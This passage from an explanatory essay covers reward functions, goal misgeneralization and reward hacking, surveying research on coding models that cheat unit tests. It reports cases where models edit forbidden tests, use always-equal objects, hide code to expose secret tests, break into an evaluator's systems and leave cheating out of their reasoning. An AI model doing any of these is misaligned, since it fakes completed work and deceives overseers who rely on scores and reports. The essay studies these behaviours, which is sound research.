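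At first the animal may fear the hidden spider anyway. It has learned that visible spiders are bad, and the two situations share many concepts, so the value function generalizes from one to the other. But each encounter with a hidden spider then provides a lesson. The sensory circuit detects nothing and the reward is 0. A simple learning rule moves the value *V* a fraction α of the way toward the reward that arrives:

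V ← V + α(r − V).

If *V* starts at −1 and α is 0.1, each encounter with r = 0 multiplies *V* by 0.9, so after *n* encounters V = −(0.9)ⁿ. The learned fear weakens as *V* moves toward zero, reaching about −0.59 after 5 encounters, −0.35 after 10 and −0.12 after 20. Throughout, the animal can remain certain that a spider is there.

Byrnes also points out that the animal learns to close its eyes when it sees a spider. If a spider in view has a value of −1 and a spider out of view has a value of −0.12, closing its eyes raises the value by 0.88. This resembles the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes, but the animal's value function initially treated the hidden spider correctly, and accurate training on the sensory reward removed the fear.

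The calculation assumes that nothing bad follows from the encounters. If the spider comes into view in one encounter out of ten, the average reward is −0.1 and *V* settles around that level. If it bites, pain adds a further penalty. The animal can thus learn to fear hidden things in proportion to their later effects on its senses. Training removes the fear entirely only when the harm never affects a sensor that contributes to the reward. The animal also has to go through the encounters, because *V* does not change without them.

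Byrnes calls the animal's initial fear generalization "downstream" of the reward signal, because only the value function generalizes, not the reward that trains it. His alternative is "upstream" generalization, in which a learned predictor detects the resemblance between the two situations and causes a real negative reward when the animal merely believes that a spider is near. If this reward is −0.6, the same learning rule takes *V* from −1 to about −0.65 after 20 encounters and then ever closer to −0.6, so more experience no longer removes the fear.

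This works only if the predictor avoids the same correction. If it were updated every time the spider circuit detected nothing, its output would fade too. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes letting such a predictor learn only when the relevant thing is present to the senses. Byrnes applies this to compassion, suggesting that people learn to recognize others from faces, voices and touch, and that the resulting detector keeps responding to thoughts of absent people without learning from their absence. This is a hypothesis about brain circuits. In an artificial agent, the equivalent would be a reward that depends on the agent's internal states as well as its senses, which is rare in reinforcement learning.

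### When value and reward rank plans differently

The spider's reward differs from the value function because training changes a value that was right. The two can also differ because training never covered the situation. According to Byrnes, an agent that makes complex plans generally judges them with its learned value function, not the reward function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward in the situations that occur but does little to constrain its output elsewhere, and an inventive plan is likely to lead to a new situation. Once the agent has carried out the plan, the actual reward corrects the value function. Byrnes observes that for some plans this correction comes too late, for example if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function.

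A toy version of the apricot robot shows how training can leave the value function undetermined. Suppose its world model has two variables. A is 1 if an apricot is on the plate and B is 1 if someone or something presses the button. The value of a situation is

V = w_A·A + w_B·B,

and after each trial, every variable that equals 1 has its weight changed by α(r − V). During training, the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate, and each press gives a reward of 1. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then predicts the reward perfectly. If both weights start at 0, they rise together and settle at 0.5 each.

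Now the robot imagines two new plans. It could press the button itself with the plate empty, or put an apricot on the plate while the person is away. The actual reward would be 1 for the first plan and 0 for the second, while the scores under the designer's goal would be the reverse. The value function gives both plans 0.5, so it matches neither the reward nor the designer's goal, despite perfect performance in training.

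Byrnes calls this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent pursues a learned goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. He distinguishes this from specification gaming, where the reward function itself gives a high score to behavior the designer did not want.

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right end. When tested on levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, and the coin was visible on the screen. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned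 the same reward on the training levels, so training could not favor one goal over the other. The agents did not plan with a world model, so the experiment is better evidence that training data can leave a goal ambiguous than that a planner's value function will fail this way.

Byrnes thinks people provide the clearest examples. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function scores the plan to take it as bad, and the value function determines the choice. Some people go further and change what they will find rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone. This is sensible from the person's point of view. But if an agent edits the reward function its programmer wrote, Byrnes says, the programmer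 will find it hard to predict what the agent will end up trying to do.

A value function is supposed to estimate all future reward, so the drug example does not clearly show that value and reward diverge. Addiction can bring illness, withdrawal and the loss of friends, so a low value for the drug may be an accurate forecast, even if the first dose would be very pleasant. The example would show a divergence only if the person refused a drug that would increase their total reward over a lifetime. It does show, more narrowly, that a planner can reject an experience without ever having received the reward for it.

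### Does the agent come to seek the signal?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward if it uses a learned value function to choose plans. In his account, the training process uses reward to strengthen whatever computations in the agent led to it. If the agent gets reward after putting apricots on plates, training may strengthen computations that lead to putting apricots on plates. It doesn't follow that the agent represents the reward number or would take over the reward channel to increase it. Ring and Orseau, by contrast, predict in their analysis of the delusion box that a reward-seeking agent will take over the channel.

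Ring and Orseau's position starts from an agent that seeks reward by definition, while Turner's starts from one produced by training. The toy robot shows what each prediction requires.

Suppose the robot's early world model has a variable for the apricot but none for the button. Training raises the apricot weight to 1. Later the world model gains a button variable with a weight of 0. The robot already predicts the reward perfectly, so r − V is 0 and the new weight stays at 0. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. The robot gives a value of 0 to pressing the button without an apricot and a value of 1 to an apricot that nobody sees. Its world model can predict the reward number like any other input, so it may correctly predict that a press would change that number to 1, but the robot doesn't use this prediction when it chooses.

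A second robot learns about the button first. Its button weight reaches 1 before it has any variable for apricots, and the same effect then keeps the apricot weight at 0. This robot presses the button itself as soon as it finds a way to reach it. Both robots received the same reward for the same successful trials and predict that reward equally well, but only the second behaves as Ring and Orseau would expect.

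For Turner's prediction to hold, the agent's values must attach to something other than the signal, and later training must not change them. The apricot-first robot meets the second condition as long as it never presses the button. It has no motive to press it, since it gives that plan a value of 0, but it could do so by accident during random exploration. An agent with more foresight could avoid such accidents on purpose. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", and Byrnes gives the example of staying away from cigarettes to avoid getting addicted.

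An agent could also protect its values against self-deception. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) imagines someone who thinks the moon is wonderful while a villain threatens to blow it up. This person wouldn't choose to be tricked into believing the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they judge that plan by their current values, and it would do nothing to save the real moon. A commenter objected that people deceive themselves all the time. Judging plans by current values gives an agent a reason to avoid self-deception, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice every case.

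The signal-seeking prediction holds if the agent's scores for imagined futures accurately predict the signal, even in futures where the agent tampers with it. AIXI meets this condition without having to try tampering, because its hypotheses predict the reward channel itself. A trained agent can meet it through experience. According to a reply in the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, most reinforcement learning algorithms produce an agent whose actions maximize the reward function after unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent has fully explored. Outside this limiting case, according to the same reply, the trained agent might not care about the reward function or even be aware of it.

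Agents like Dreamer 4 fall between these cases. They contain a reward head that predicts reward, and training pushes the policy to maximize its output. But the reward head learned from recordings of ordinary play, which don't determine what it would predict for a future in which the agent rewires its own reward channel. The policy will pursue whatever the reward head relies on, which could be the variables that caused the reward in training or a variable for the reward signal itself. Either policy could be described as maximizing predicted reward, so that description does not settle the disagreement.

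### Too much training and too little

Further training can change which of these agents the designers get. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two learning processes in a brain-like agent. One updates the world model from sensory input, as when a person learns the capital of Uganda. The other updates desires from the reward function, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Together, they make the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely. If that function contains errors, the agent learns to exploit them. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that learns from human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback.

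The apricot-first toy robot has weights of 1 for the apricot and 0 for the button. Suppose that exploration now makes it press the button itself, with an empty plate, once before each ordinary delivery. The first press brings a reward of 1 when the robot predicted 0, so the button weight rises. On the next delivery, the sum of the two weights is higher than the reward, so both fall a little. With α = 0.1, the apricot weight drops to about 0.15 after 50 such rounds, and the button weight reaches about 0.90. In the long run they approach 0 and 1. The robot has then correctly learned its reward function, including the reward for pressing the button with an empty plate, which was its designers' mistake.

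One remedy for specification gaming is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point while its world model continues to learn. Byrnes thinks this can help, but he considers a simple cutoff too crude. A cutoff works if the agent learns the intended goal before it learns the errors in the reward function, as a statistical model may fit the real pattern in its data before it fits the noise. Byrnes doubts that the intended goal generally comes first. For example, an agent may learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the former is connected to other people's immediate reactions. Both goals require a model of what other people believe, and he sees no reason to expect the better one to be simpler.

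If an agent's values freeze partway through training, its goals also depend on the path training took. The apricot-first and button-first robots end up with opposite goals because their world models gained the same two variables in a different order. In a large network, the order could depend on the training environment, on which variables are easier to learn, or even on the random numbers that initialize the network. Designers can at least read the reward function of a fully trained agent and work out which strategies would score well, but they have nothing comparable to read for an agent whose values froze partway.

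Byrnes considers this path dependence the lesser danger of stopping early, because people may still be able to make reasonable guesses about the outcome. He worries more about how a frozen desire for something like "human flourishing" would apply to situations unlike any in training, as the associations that make up the concept change. He also notes that an agent may freeze its own desires, by avoiding experiences that would change them or by altering its learning process. Programmers would welcome this if the agent had acquired the values they intended, but otherwise it would prevent them from correcting those values.

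Byrnes does not resolve the dilemma, though he thinks selective limits on updating are more promising than a general cutoff. Stopping the updates partway does not work for the toy robot. After 20 of the rounds described above, its apricot weight is about 0.50 and its button weight is about 0.66. The robot still values apricots, but if it must choose between delivering one unseen and pressing the button over an empty plate, it presses the button.

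## Does the gap grow as agents become more capable?

If the arguments about the photograph and the delusion box are right, an agent that becomes more capable while its evaluator stays the same should find more ways to get a high score without producing the intended result. Researchers can test this by scoring agents of different capability with the same evaluator and separately measuring how well each agent produces the intended result.

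Most of these experiments use a traffic-flow formula, a reward model or a set of unit tests as the evaluator, rather than a sense organ. A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge an answer. Unit tests are short pieces of code that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with expected values. These evaluators are relevant because, like a sensory goal, each one checks only a small part of what the agent knows or can change. A coding agent may have a detailed idea of what a program is for, while its unit tests check a few dozen outputs. A reward model can have billions of parameters, but its only input is the text of a request and an answer.

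### Simulated worlds with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments. In one, the agent drives some of the cars on a road full of simulated human drivers. In another, it tightens or relaxes social distancing during a COVID outbreak in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it doses insulin in a diabetes simulator, and in the fourth, it flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

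For each environment, Pan and colleagues wrote a "true" reward that represents what a designer might want, and one or more imperfect substitutes called proxy rewards. They trained agents on nine proxies in all and also scored the agents on the true rewards. Some proxies gave part of the goal too little weight, some replaced it with something related, and others measured it on only part of the road.

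The clearest failure involved a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalized long commutes, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to let the car merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which can increase the proxy reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars average 20 meters per second when one of them merges. If stopping that car lets the other nineteen drive at 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

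Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, the drop came abruptly at a certain size, along with a change in strategy like the one on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It makes failures hard to predict, because smaller networks show little sign of them.

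Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. The COVID agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, so testing more people gives it a better picture of the outbreak. When the researchers increased testing and left the proxy unchanged, the agent's proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. Finer control over the cars' acceleration had a similar effect.

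Four of the proxies caused no such drop. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points. A stronger agent evidently widens the gap only if it can find a behavior that the proxy favors and the designers don't. A few Riverraid agents did find one, using a bug to keep the plane motionless at the start of the level.

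The result also depends on what counts as the true reward. The insulin agent's proxy was medical risk, which larger networks reduced more than smaller ones did. Pan and colleagues count this case as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, and the larger networks used more insulin. If the true reward had been the patient's health alone, the larger networks would have done better.

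### Optimizing against a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same problem in language models. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained and checked smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

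Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used *d*, the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the best of 1,000 answers has a *d* of about 2.4.

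If the original model's average gold score is 0, the average after optimization closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α determines the early gain and β determines how fast further optimization reverses it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gold score is 1 at that point and falls back to 0 at d = 4, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment that went up to 60,000.

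The curves show that the score and the result diverge with more optimization, but not whether they diverge more for a more capable agent. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model gave better answers at the start and gained less from optimization. But the two models had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers had expected the larger model to peak much sooner.

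This finding counts against the claim that stronger agents always widen the gap, though two model sizes are not much evidence. Both models could already write reasonable answers at the start, whereas the agents in the traffic simulation had to learn to drive from nothing. The larger traffic agents found a strategy that the smaller ones missed. The experiment leaves out errors by human judges, such as approving a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

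*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. In its experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length, so greater capacity reduced one common error.

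A better evaluator can also narrow the gap. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. But a larger reward model isn't always better when the models differ in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a weakness in reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the model. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

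### Coding tests that no honest program can pass

More recent experiments mostly use language models that write software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often such models exploit unit tests. It takes programming tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and edits the tests to contradict the written description, so that a model can't pass them honestly. If the description implies that f(2) = 4, a "one-off" version of the task changes the expected value to 5, while a "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the false one. The main instructions tell the model to stop and report a flawed test, so every pass is cheating.

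GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software with many files, but only 2.9 percent of those from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a single function. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the pass rates were 54 percent for GPT-5, 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for OpenAI's o3. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as counting how often a test called a function and changing the answer on the second call. In one case GPT-5 defined an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

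Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, though they found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions made an even larger difference. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under loose instructions and 1 percent under strict ones. On the SWE-bench version, its rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could flag a task for a human and quit. GPT-5's abilities were the same throughout, so capability alone can't explain how often it cheats.

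A similar problem affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

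| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, but the highest is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, so the ratio is not a good measure of the gap. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation shows that cheating can make a strong model's score almost meaningless, but not that the model cheated more because it was stronger.

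Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared models on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features as a user would. They measured the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One agent did so with a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers.

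Stronger models had smaller gaps in this experiment, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But a weak programmer who makes an honest attempt may also write features that fail to work together, so part of the trend probably reflects skill. The gap also depended on task length. Its 90th percentile, a measure of the worst runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. People tend to give longer tasks to stronger models, so the gap could grow in practice even if stronger models do better on each task.

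### Stronger models that cheat less

Several other measurements from 2026 also fail to support a simple link between strength and cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports both success and exploitation for models that carry out tasks with software tools:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
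| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The two models with the highest success rates here never used an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models on 21 games with built-in loopholes, also highlights two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that won often and rarely used exploits. But how often a model exploited one kind of loophole did not predict how often it exploited another, so a model that rarely uses exploits on one benchmark may use them more often on another.

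Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of these tests, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of the problems, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rate fell to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6, so the newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction.

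In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which models search a simulated computer system for a hidden code. AISI reported that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. It attributes much of the variation to developers' training methods. It adds that a stronger model can do more damage even if it cheats no more often. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. The attempt failed and caused no damage.

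Low rates can be misleading if a model hides its cheating. AISI found that models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning and did not reliably admit to it afterwards. METR says it could become more worried about misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. *ImpossibleBench* is less exposed to this problem because its tasks can be passed only by cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked other language models to spot the cheating from transcripts, those models caught only 42 to 65 percent of it on the SWE-bench tasks. But even with impossible tasks, a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test.

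### Search, knowledge of the evaluator and habit

These conflicting results are easier to understand if "more capable" can refer to several changes. An agent may search more effectively for high scores, whatever produces them. It may learn to model the evaluator and use that model to predict what will score well. Or its training may have strengthened a habit of taking shortcuts, which persists when nobody is giving rewards.

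Best-of-*n* sampling provides the clearest evidence that search is responsible. The language model stays the same and only the number of answers increases, so neither a new habit nor new knowledge of the evaluator can explain why the gold score eventually falls. The traffic agents also received no information about the evaluator. They observed the positions and speeds of nearby cars and learned by trial and error that a car stopped on the ramp leads to a high reward.

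Search seems to explain less of the cheating by today's language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could exploit the rules, such as a sales job in which an agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. It also varied one form of search, how much the models could reason before acting. All six models compared this way exploited the rules more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating.

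An agent that can model its evaluator should be able to find an exploit without trying many options. In one of the settings, for example, the agent has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file and read the scoring program, which checked only whether every answer was present and had the right format. It then made up a summary of the missing article. It didn't need repeated attempts because it could work out from the code what would score well.

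Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced cheating to almost zero. This fits the same explanation, since the agents no longer knew what the tests expected. But they also could no longer edit the tests, so the result does not show how much that knowledge mattered.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures this knowledge more directly, by rating how well a model can predict what a flawed evaluator will accept and explain how to exploit it. In its experiments, models began to exploit the evaluator visibly only once they also showed this knowledge, so the knowledge may be necessary for some exploits. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased the knowledge score in all three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including from 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3. The paper concludes that safety behavior can partly keep models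 from acting on this knowledge.

A model can also be wrong about what its evaluator is measuring. The news site Forkast describes a test by Apollo, another evaluation group, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what was being measured and adjust its behavior accordingly. In about 70 percent of these cases it guessed completely wrong, so its strategy did not work.

The best evidence for habit comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs, in which the second model had been trained from the first, mostly on math and coding problems that a program can check. In all four pairs the second model exploited the rules more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. One would expect this pattern if training on automatically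 checked problems strengthens shortcuts that then spread to other tasks. The pattern resembles goal misgeneralization, because "make the tests pass" and "write a correct program" can earn the same reward during training.

DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, treats this comparison as only suggestive because it covers one model family and one set of tasks. The survey also argues that differences in cheating between models can't show the effect of size, since the models also differ in training, prompts and design.

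The comparisons before and after training have a related weakness, because the same training also improves a model's abilities. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that some of the original models struggled with complicated tasks, such as the one with the missing article, and never got far enough to cheat. The large increase in cheating in coding settings may therefore reflect both a stronger habit and greater skill. Habit still explains the differences between developers, and the newer models that cheat less, better than capability does. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train or instruct a model, even if its evaluator keeps the same flaws. In the eight settings, telling models not to exploit particular features of the task reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it.

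## How brains connect fixed sensory circuits to learned concepts

Animal brains contain simple evaluators too. A newborn has circuits that respond to sweetness, pain and sudden movement, and these circuits change little over its life. People learn concepts such as friendship, debt and death later. Yet adults fear death and want to see their friends, so something must link the early circuits to these learned concepts.

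### What a genome can wire up

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly specify the link between fixed sensory circuits and learned concepts. Genes can guide a nerve fiber to a place that exists in every normal brain, such as the location of the retina's ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye. Turner accepts that a genome could therefore specify a circuit that takes input from these cells, detects cute faces and releases reward.

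The concept of death has no such fixed place. It probably forms in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which Turner thinks starts out with random connections. If so, the neurons that encode death would be in different places in different people and might use different codes. Even the broad area that processes language varies between people. So Turner infers that no inherited circuit can fire only when a person thinks about death.

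Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. They can't tie that goal to the AI's concept of a tree before training because the concept doesn't exist yet, although unlike the genome, they can examine the network after training. By the same reasoning, Turner doubts that any inherited circuit detects when someone is thinking about family, gaining power or manipulating their own rewards. He also doubts that people inherit a procedure for updating their values when their ontology changes, as when a child who loves animals learns that animals consist of cells.

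Turner's claim is narrower than the title. He accepts that genes indirectly shape the whole adult brain, just as engineers indirectly determine a trained network by choosing its data and learning algorithm. He also notes that his conclusion could hold even if the cortex does not start out random.

A commenter on Turner's essay cites evidence that even basic vision depends on experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A 1966 comparison of 16 societies found that American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected by the illusion. This suggests that experience can change how people see, but not where in the brain their concepts form.

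Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true. First, the genome may use a practical way to locate learned concepts. Second, it may locate them in a way that AI engineers can't copy. Third, it may be unable to directly reach most of the interesting things people think about, so human values must arise some other way. Turner favors the third possibility, and he thinks either the first or the third would be important for AI alignment. If the first is true, engineers might be able to copy the genome's method. If the third is true, people come to care about one another without any inherited circuit that finds their concept of a person.

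Turner argues that people don't care about others mainly because of an inherited circuit that connects to wherever the concept of a person usually forms in the brain. Such a circuit could work if concepts formed in predictable positions. Edge detectors develop first, then shape detectors, then a concept of people that builds on shapes, and each might usually appear in the same position relative to the last. But the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. If it were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind should care less, but they don't.

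This is a good argument against circuits that rely on position, but a circuit might find a concept in some other way. Turner allowed for this, at first giving a chance of less than 4 percent that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 8 percent. In August 2022 he lowered that estimate to 3 percent, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of instinct theory from the 1950s. Lehrman had argued that calling a chick's pecking "innate" explains nothing about how it develops, which research had traced to movements inside the egg.

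### Finding a concept by what activates it

A participant in the discussion proposed that the genome could encode a few compressed images of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could connect to whichever neuron responded most strongly to those images, regardless of the neuron's position. A few examples could similarly identify death as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The examples would only have to pick out the best match among the concepts a person has already learned, so people with somewhat different ideas of death could still acquire the same fear.

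Turner agreed that such a scheme is possible in principle but thought it would probably fail in practice. He gave all ideas of this kind a combined chance of about 4 to 8 percent. Another reply pointed out that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and not just a long sleep. If people inherited an aversion to the concept, children should dislike death as soon as they understand it. Adults could also work out that death is bad because it prevents them from getting other things they want.

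Someone else suggested testing whether any gene's only noticeable effect is to change how people think about seeking power. If such a gene existed, the genome would seem to have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. Quintin Pope, who developed a broader theory of human values with Turner, replied that he and Turner both accept that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power, and are asking how genes do so.

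*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behavior genetics to criticize the broader theory. But inherited differences in values do not require a circuit that locates concepts. A gene that makes a baby's reward circuits respond more strongly to smiles could affect how sociable the adult becomes, even if no circuit detects the thought of a friend. Learning can also have inherited biases. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers surveys proposals that humans have specialized learning mechanisms, including some that help them acquire their culture's values quickly. Such a mechanism could direct learning toward particular things without containing the finished concept.

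### The objection from bodily signals

In the discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Turner's starting assumption. He argues that animals had circuits for regulating their internal state, avoiding danger and seeking mates long before the cortex evolved, so the genome did not have to attach goals to a blank cortex using only raw sights and sounds. These older circuits act on the body through hormones, heart rate and muscle tension, and the cortex receives information about these changes through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition.

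In Kulveit's account, the cortex learns to predict these bodily signals along with everything else it senses. When a person recognizes a lion, for example, the recognition triggers older circuits that release stress hormones, and the person feels their heart race. To predict the racing heart, the person's world model has to represent lions in a way that connects them to it. According to a later review posted under the essay, learned concepts are bound to the older circuits "by default", since the brain forms them partly to predict what those circuits do. The review's everyday evidence is that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can produce bodily fear.

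The premise that control circuits came first has good support. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reconstructs the history of the brain as the gradual extension of feedback control into the world. An early animal short of nutrients moved at random, which tended to bring it to richer water, where the better supply stopped the movement. Neurons appeared roughly 750 to 800 million years ago, at the boundary between the body and its surroundings. Cisek stresses that evolution must modify what already exists, because a change that disrupts an early stage of development usually ruins the later ones.

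*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that many ancient circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord are still essential in mammals, and that the cortex influences behavior through older motor centers.

Brain imaging shows that the necessary connections exist in humans. Kleckner et al. (2017) tested the hypothesis that one brain system both senses the body and controls its organs. Mass General Brigham's *State of the Art 7 Tesla MRI Maps Human Brain* describes more recent work in which researchers used a high-resolution scanner to look for the direct connections that animal studies had found in this system. They confirmed all the connections between areas of the cortex and 96 percent of those involving deeper areas. Signals can travel in both directions between areas that help manage the body's needs and areas that sense its condition.

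Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked whether anyone knows that these circuits give the genome access to learned mental models, since that was the question under debate. He expected that some of what the review describes does happen, and asked for evidence of "meaningful access to abstract concepts."

The history and anatomy above show that bodily signals reach the cortex and that the cortex can influence the body, but not that abstract concepts are tied to bodily signals from the start. The example of the armed stranger shows that an adult's thought can trigger fear, but ordinary learning could have created that connection years after the concept formed. Kulveit says it is unclear whether his mechanism counts as direct or indirect access. If indirect access through learning is enough for him, his account is compatible with the third of Turner's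 possibilities. There is still disagreement about how reliably the right concepts become connected. Kulveit thinks bodily signals make it fairly easy for the genome to specify goals such as sex and love for family, while a commenter questions how those signals would help with family.

### Byrnes's learned predictors

Byrnes proposes a more detailed mechanism, described in an article in the magazine Asterisk. He divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem", mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds the world model and makes plans. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution has largely fixed. It acts as the evaluator by determining what the learning subsystem receives as reward.

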